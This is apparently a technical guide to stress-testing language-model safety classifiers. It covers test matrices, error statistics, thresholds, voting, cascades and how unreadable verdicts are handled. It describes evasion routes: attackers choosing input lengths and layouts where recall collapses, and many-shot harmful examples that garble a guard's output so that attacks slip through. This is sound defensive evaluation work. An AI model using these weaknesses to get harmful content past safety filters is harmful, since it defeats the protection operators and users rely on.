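The test starts from a set of labelled passages, some harmful and some harmless. The operator puts every passage into every combination of format, length and position, and each combination is one cell of the matrix. Because all cells contain the same passages, a difference in results between two cells can't come from one having harder passages.

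The choice of lengths and positions can follow *LongGuard*, which uses eight lengths and five positions. For formats, the six components that Seleznyov and colleagues varied are a good starting list. A smaller grid of four formats, four lengths (500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens) and three positions is enough to begin with, and has 48 cells. Running 300 harmful and 300 harmless passages through every cell takes 28,800 model calls and about 306 million tokens. At Mistral's listed price of $0.20 per million tokens for its 14-billion-parameter model, the test costs about $61, so labelling the passages will probably cost more than running it.

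The variations must not change the correct verdict. Golsefid checked this and also classified each altered problem by how much its text had actually changed, not by how much change was requested. The equivalent in a length test is to count the tokens in the finished prompt as the server receives it.

Each cell needs four figures: recall, false-alarm rate, flip rate compared with a reference cell (such as short messages in the normal template), and the share of unreadable outputs. Unreadable outputs need their own column because a real filter either blocks every message that produces one or lets them all through, whereas *LongGuard* counts all such outputs as wrong.

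The flip rate is misleading without the recall, because a filter that labels everything benign has a flip rate of zero. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. As they gradually degraded a series of images, accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, yet the predictions changed less often from one image to the next.

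It also helps to record where performance first breaks down. Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level of disturbance at which its accuracy drops below 80% of its undisturbed score. For six of *LongGuard*'s classifiers, with chatbot conversations as filler, mean recall on the shortest inputs was 68.7%, so the equivalent limit for recall is 55%. Recall was 59.3% at 512 words and 44.0% at 2,048, so the collapse came between those lengths. It came in the same range when the filler was program code or Chinese text. As with effective context length, the operator should also set an absolute minimum.

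### The worst cell and the average

Wherever an attacker can choose the input, the worst cell is the right criterion for recall. If 47 cells have a recall of 76% and one has 25%, the average is still 75%. But the sender of an email chooses its length, its layout and where the harmful passage goes, and a sender who finds the weak cell gets three out of four attacks through.

The operator chooses the template around the message, and an attacker can't change it, so only the cells with that template should count in deciding whether to reject the model. If nobody has a motive to manipulate the input, the average over ordinary traffic is the better guide.

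The false-alarm rate should also be averaged, since the senders of harmless mail aren't trying to get it blocked. The average should be weighted by how common each kind of message is. If 90% of harmless messages are short, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 10% are long, with a rate of 12%, the overall rate is 3%. The worst cell is still worth reporting, because a legal department that mostly receives long contracts will have a rate close to 12%.

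### What the rates mean in real traffic

This example assumes that 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful and that the filter wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The table's two recall figures are averages across *LongGuard*'s 13 classifiers at 256 and 32,768 words, with the Qwen3Guard models in their strict setting.

| | Recall 76% | Recall 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 76 | 25 |
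| Harmful messages missed | 24 | 75 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.98% | 94.93% |

The number of missed attacks triples, while accuracy again barely changes. The people who review flagged messages would hardly notice, since their queue shrinks only from 5,071 messages to 5,020. They would read about 200 flagged messages to find one attack, compared with 67 before. An operator therefore can't tell from the number of alerts that the filter has stopped working, and has to keep testing it with labelled messages.

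### How many test messages are enough

A perfect score on a small test proves little. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 trials this is 13.9%, so a model that made no mistakes on 20 prompts may still fail on about one in seven. Excluding a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and excluding 0.1% takes about 3,000. (A handy approximation is $3/n$.)

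When there are some failures, a Wilson interval gives the range of plausible true rates. Let $\hat p$ be the observed rate. The interval contains every true rate $p$ for which the observed one lies within $z$ standard errors, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

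The simpler textbook interval puts $\hat p$ in place of $p$ under the root in the first formula. After 20 trials without a failure, that interval runs from 0% to 0%, which is absurd. Wilson's runs from 0% to 16%. (This is slightly higher than the 13.9% above because it is an approximation and allows for error in both directions.)

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a Wilson interval for how often a monitoring system detected a change in a classifier's inputs. The system detected the change in 694 of 800 tests, or 86.8%, with an interval from 84.2% to 88.9%. A matrix cell usually has fewer items and therefore a wider interval. If a filter catches 76 of 100 harmful messages, its true recall is probably between 67% and 83%.

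These calculations assume independent trials. Twenty versions of one phishing email are closer to one trial than to twenty, because a model that misses the first version will probably miss most of the others.

In a large matrix, some cells can look weak by chance. Suppose the true recall is 76% in all 48 cells, and each cell has its own 100 harmful messages. The lowest measured recall would still be nearly 10 points too low on average. Using the same messages in every cell reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so the operator should retest the worst few cells with new messages before concluding that they are weak. Excluding a 1% failure rate in all 48 cells at once also takes more trials per cell, about 680 without a failure instead of the 300 needed for a single cell.

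Picking the best cell, by contrast, makes the filter look better than it is. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured this bias in *False Floors* by choosing among up to 44 language models on 393 harmful requests. They compared the model that did best on the test requests with the one that had done best on other requests. When they split the requests at random, the second model gave harmful answers 0.3 to 3 percentage points more often. When the test requests came from categories that weren't used to choose the second model, the gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points. With all 44 models to choose from, the first model gave no harmful answers, and the second gave them to 11.3% of requests.

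Choosing a template or a threshold carries the same risk. An operator should choose them using one set of messages and measure the result on another, ideally one that includes kinds of attack missing from the first.

### Configuration choices

The matrix shows where a filter is weak. The operator can then change the configuration, but every change has a price.

| Choice | What it fixes | What it costs |
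|---|---|---|
| One fixed template | The operator's own layout no longer varies | A new test after each change of model, template or serving software |
| Ranking the labels by probability | No unreadable answers, and a score for setting thresholds | Access to the probabilities, and a prompt that puts the label where the software looks for it |
| A separate threshold for each range of lengths | The false-alarm rate stays level as messages grow | Labelled messages of every length |
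| Shorter inputs | Less dilution | Cutting can remove the attack, and checking in pieces adds false alarms |
| Several formats per message | Fewer verdicts that depend on layout | Several times the computation |
| Passing uncertain cases to a larger model | Better verdicts on some hard messages | A second model, delays, and no help with confident mistakes |
| Blocking messages with unreadable verdicts | An attack can't get through by garbling the answer | Legitimate messages stop when the model or server fails |

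### Setting thresholds

If the model provides a probability $p$ that a message is harmful, the operator can derive the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Letting the message through has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed attack costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the filter should block everything with a probability above 1%.

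This works only if the probabilities fit the real traffic. Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate on a test set in which half the messages are harmful, and it gives a message a 90% probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where one message in 1,000 is harmful, the odds before reading the message are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds afterwards are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. With the costs above, the filter should let this message through.

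An alternative is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold to match it on messages labelled harmless. It takes many such messages to measure the rate precisely. If 10 of 1,000 score above the threshold, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate may be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

Separate thresholds for short and long messages can keep the false-alarm rate steady, but they can't fix a model that has become worse at telling harmful from harmless text. Qwen3Guard-Gen, tested in *LongGuard*, has strict and loose settings that work like two thresholds. On inputs of 256 words, the loose setting caught 56.5% of harmful passages and flagged 3.6% of harmless ones. At 32,768 words, the strict setting had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.8%, but caught only 33.5% of harmful passages. Switching to the strict setting for long inputs is still better than staying with the loose one,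 which caught 10.3% at that length.

### Asking more than once

If each of three queries catches an attack 76% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote catches it 85% of the time. But if each query catches it only 25% of the time, the vote catches it 16% of the time. Voting therefore makes a filter worse in the cells where it already misses most attacks.

The mistakes aren't independent either, because some messages are hard for the model every time. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of two answers to the same item. $N$ answers are then worth only as much as

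$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. Assigning a different reasoning strategy to each attempt sounds like a way to lower the correlation, but it didn't help with the competition mathematics in that study.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured a much higher correlation. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models, 11 of them below 15 billion parameters, to questions asking for a rough numerical estimate. The median correlation was 0.906, so 30 answers from one model were worth 1.1 independent ones. Combining 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas independent answers without a shared bias would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Raising the temperature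 made almost no difference. The correlation may be lower when a model sorts messages into two classes instead of estimating a number.

Taking a vote over several prompt formats should work better than repeating one prompt, because it can cancel the part of the error that comes from the layout, though not the part that comes from the message. In *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* (2026), five versions of a prompt usually produced scores within 3% to 5% of each other on 200 labelled samples, but the models confused the same malware families under every version. An operator can therefore expect a vote over formats to reduce flips more than it reduces missed attacks.

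Different models share many mistakes too, and the overlap is greater among more accurate models, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-model panels of its five best judge models. The best panel scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

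Asking different questions about the same text is more promising. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models detected the vast majority of errors in proofs when a set of prompts told them to check in different ways. But with these prompts the models also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so the researchers had to search for another set that kept false alarms down. A mail filter could use separate prompts to check the sender's address, the links and the payment request, as long as the operator measures the false-alarm rate of the combined verdict.

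### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade lets a cheap model decide the clear cases and sends the rest to an expensive one. With a risk score $s$ and two thresholds, the rule is

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the larger model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{block} & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

If the larger model costs 25 times as much per message and receives a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost per message is $1 + 25e$ times that of the small model alone. This is 3 times as much when $e$ is 8%, and 16 times when it is 60%. An operator can also send a message to the larger model when the small model gives different verdicts under different prompt formats. With three formats and disagreement on 5% of messages, the average cost is $3 + 25 \times 0.05 = 4.25$ times that of running the small model once.

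Google DeepMind uses the two-threshold rule to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a first stage that uses a probe instead of a language model. The probe is a very small classifier that reads the internal states of the chatbot it protects. It passed 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two together made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. The researchers set the thresholds on different kinds of data from those in the final test, as an operator should. They also warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the system.

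The accuracy of a cascade of safety classifiers depends heavily on which inputs it sends to the larger model. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) paired the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 with the 8-billion-parameter version. The small model had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. Perfect selection, which uses the large model only where it is right and the small one is wrong, would reach 0.81 while sending 5% of the inputs to the large model.

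Uncertainty was a poor way to find that 5%. Lee and colleagues first escalated a case whenever the small model's probability of harm was between about 11% and 89%. This rule scored 0.35 for picking the right cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. A small network trained to recognise them from the model's internal state scored 0.50. A model can be confident and wrong, and even a well-calibrated small model's probabilities don't indicate where the larger model would do better.

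If the first model in a cascade is much weaker than the second, most of the traffic may have to go to the second. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) combines a classifier of 147 million parameters with the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard. With the higher of two published thresholds, the cascade reached an F1 of 81.1 on prompts but escalated 62% of them. With the lower threshold, it reached 77.4 and escalated 43%.

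The second stage also has to be better at the task. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter security model from Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. The model chooses an answer directly and generates one only when the direct answer is uncertain. The figures below are the company's own, in percent.

| Task | Direct answer | Generated answer | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
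| Detecting phishing emails (balanced accuracy) | 92.5 | 60.1 | 92.9 |
| Detecting a model's refusals (accuracy) | 96.5 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| Judging reported security flaws (accuracy) | 83.3 | 95.8 | 87.5 |

For refusals, the cascade did worse than direct answers alone because it passed cases to the weaker method. For reported flaws, it kept too many direct answers and lost much of the advantage of generation. For phishing, it was worthwhile but only slightly more accurate than direct answers alone.

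Unusual inputs can also keep a small model from escalating to a larger one. In the image experiments by Mitra and colleagues, the small model escalated about half of the clean images but only 34% to 39% of the gradually degraded ones, even though it made more mistakes on the degraded images. Long emails could have the same effect on a mail filter, because harmless text pushes a classifier's score towards "safe". Sending every message above a certain length to the larger model avoids relying on that score.

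### When the verdict is unreadable

*PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding assistants, blocks the prompt after any failure, including invalid JSON, an unknown verdict, a network error or a classifier that takes longer than 10 seconds. The reasoning is that leaked data can't be recovered, while a wrongly blocked prompt only annoys a developer.

Another reason to block a prompt when the model's answer is unreadable is that attackers can cause such answers. One of *LongGuard*'s test sets contains prompts that put many examples of harmful conversations before the request. YuFeng-XGuard flagged only 10.6% of these prompts, mainly because the examples disrupted its output format and made 88.1% of its answers unreadable. A filter that also blocked the unreadable cases would have stopped almost all of these attacks, instead of about one in ten.

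Blocking messages that produce unreadable outputs is less useful when harmless messages produce them as often as harmful ones. On *LongGuard*'s longest inputs, neither blocking these messages nor letting them through makes WildGuard useful. Blocking them would stop about 40% of the harmful inputs and 43% of the harmless ones. If they were let through, WildGuard would stop almost none of the harmful inputs and about 3% of the harmless ones.

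A time limit can also block far more than intended, since a model that writes out its reasoning on a slow device would rarely finish within 10 seconds. Restricting the output to the permitted labels prevents most formatting failures, and the operator can send the inputs that still fail to a larger model or a person instead of rejecting them. The share of unreadable outputs is the only one of the four figures in the matrix that an operator can track in live traffic without labeled data or extra queries. A sudden rise may mean that an update has changed the template or that someone is testing the filter.
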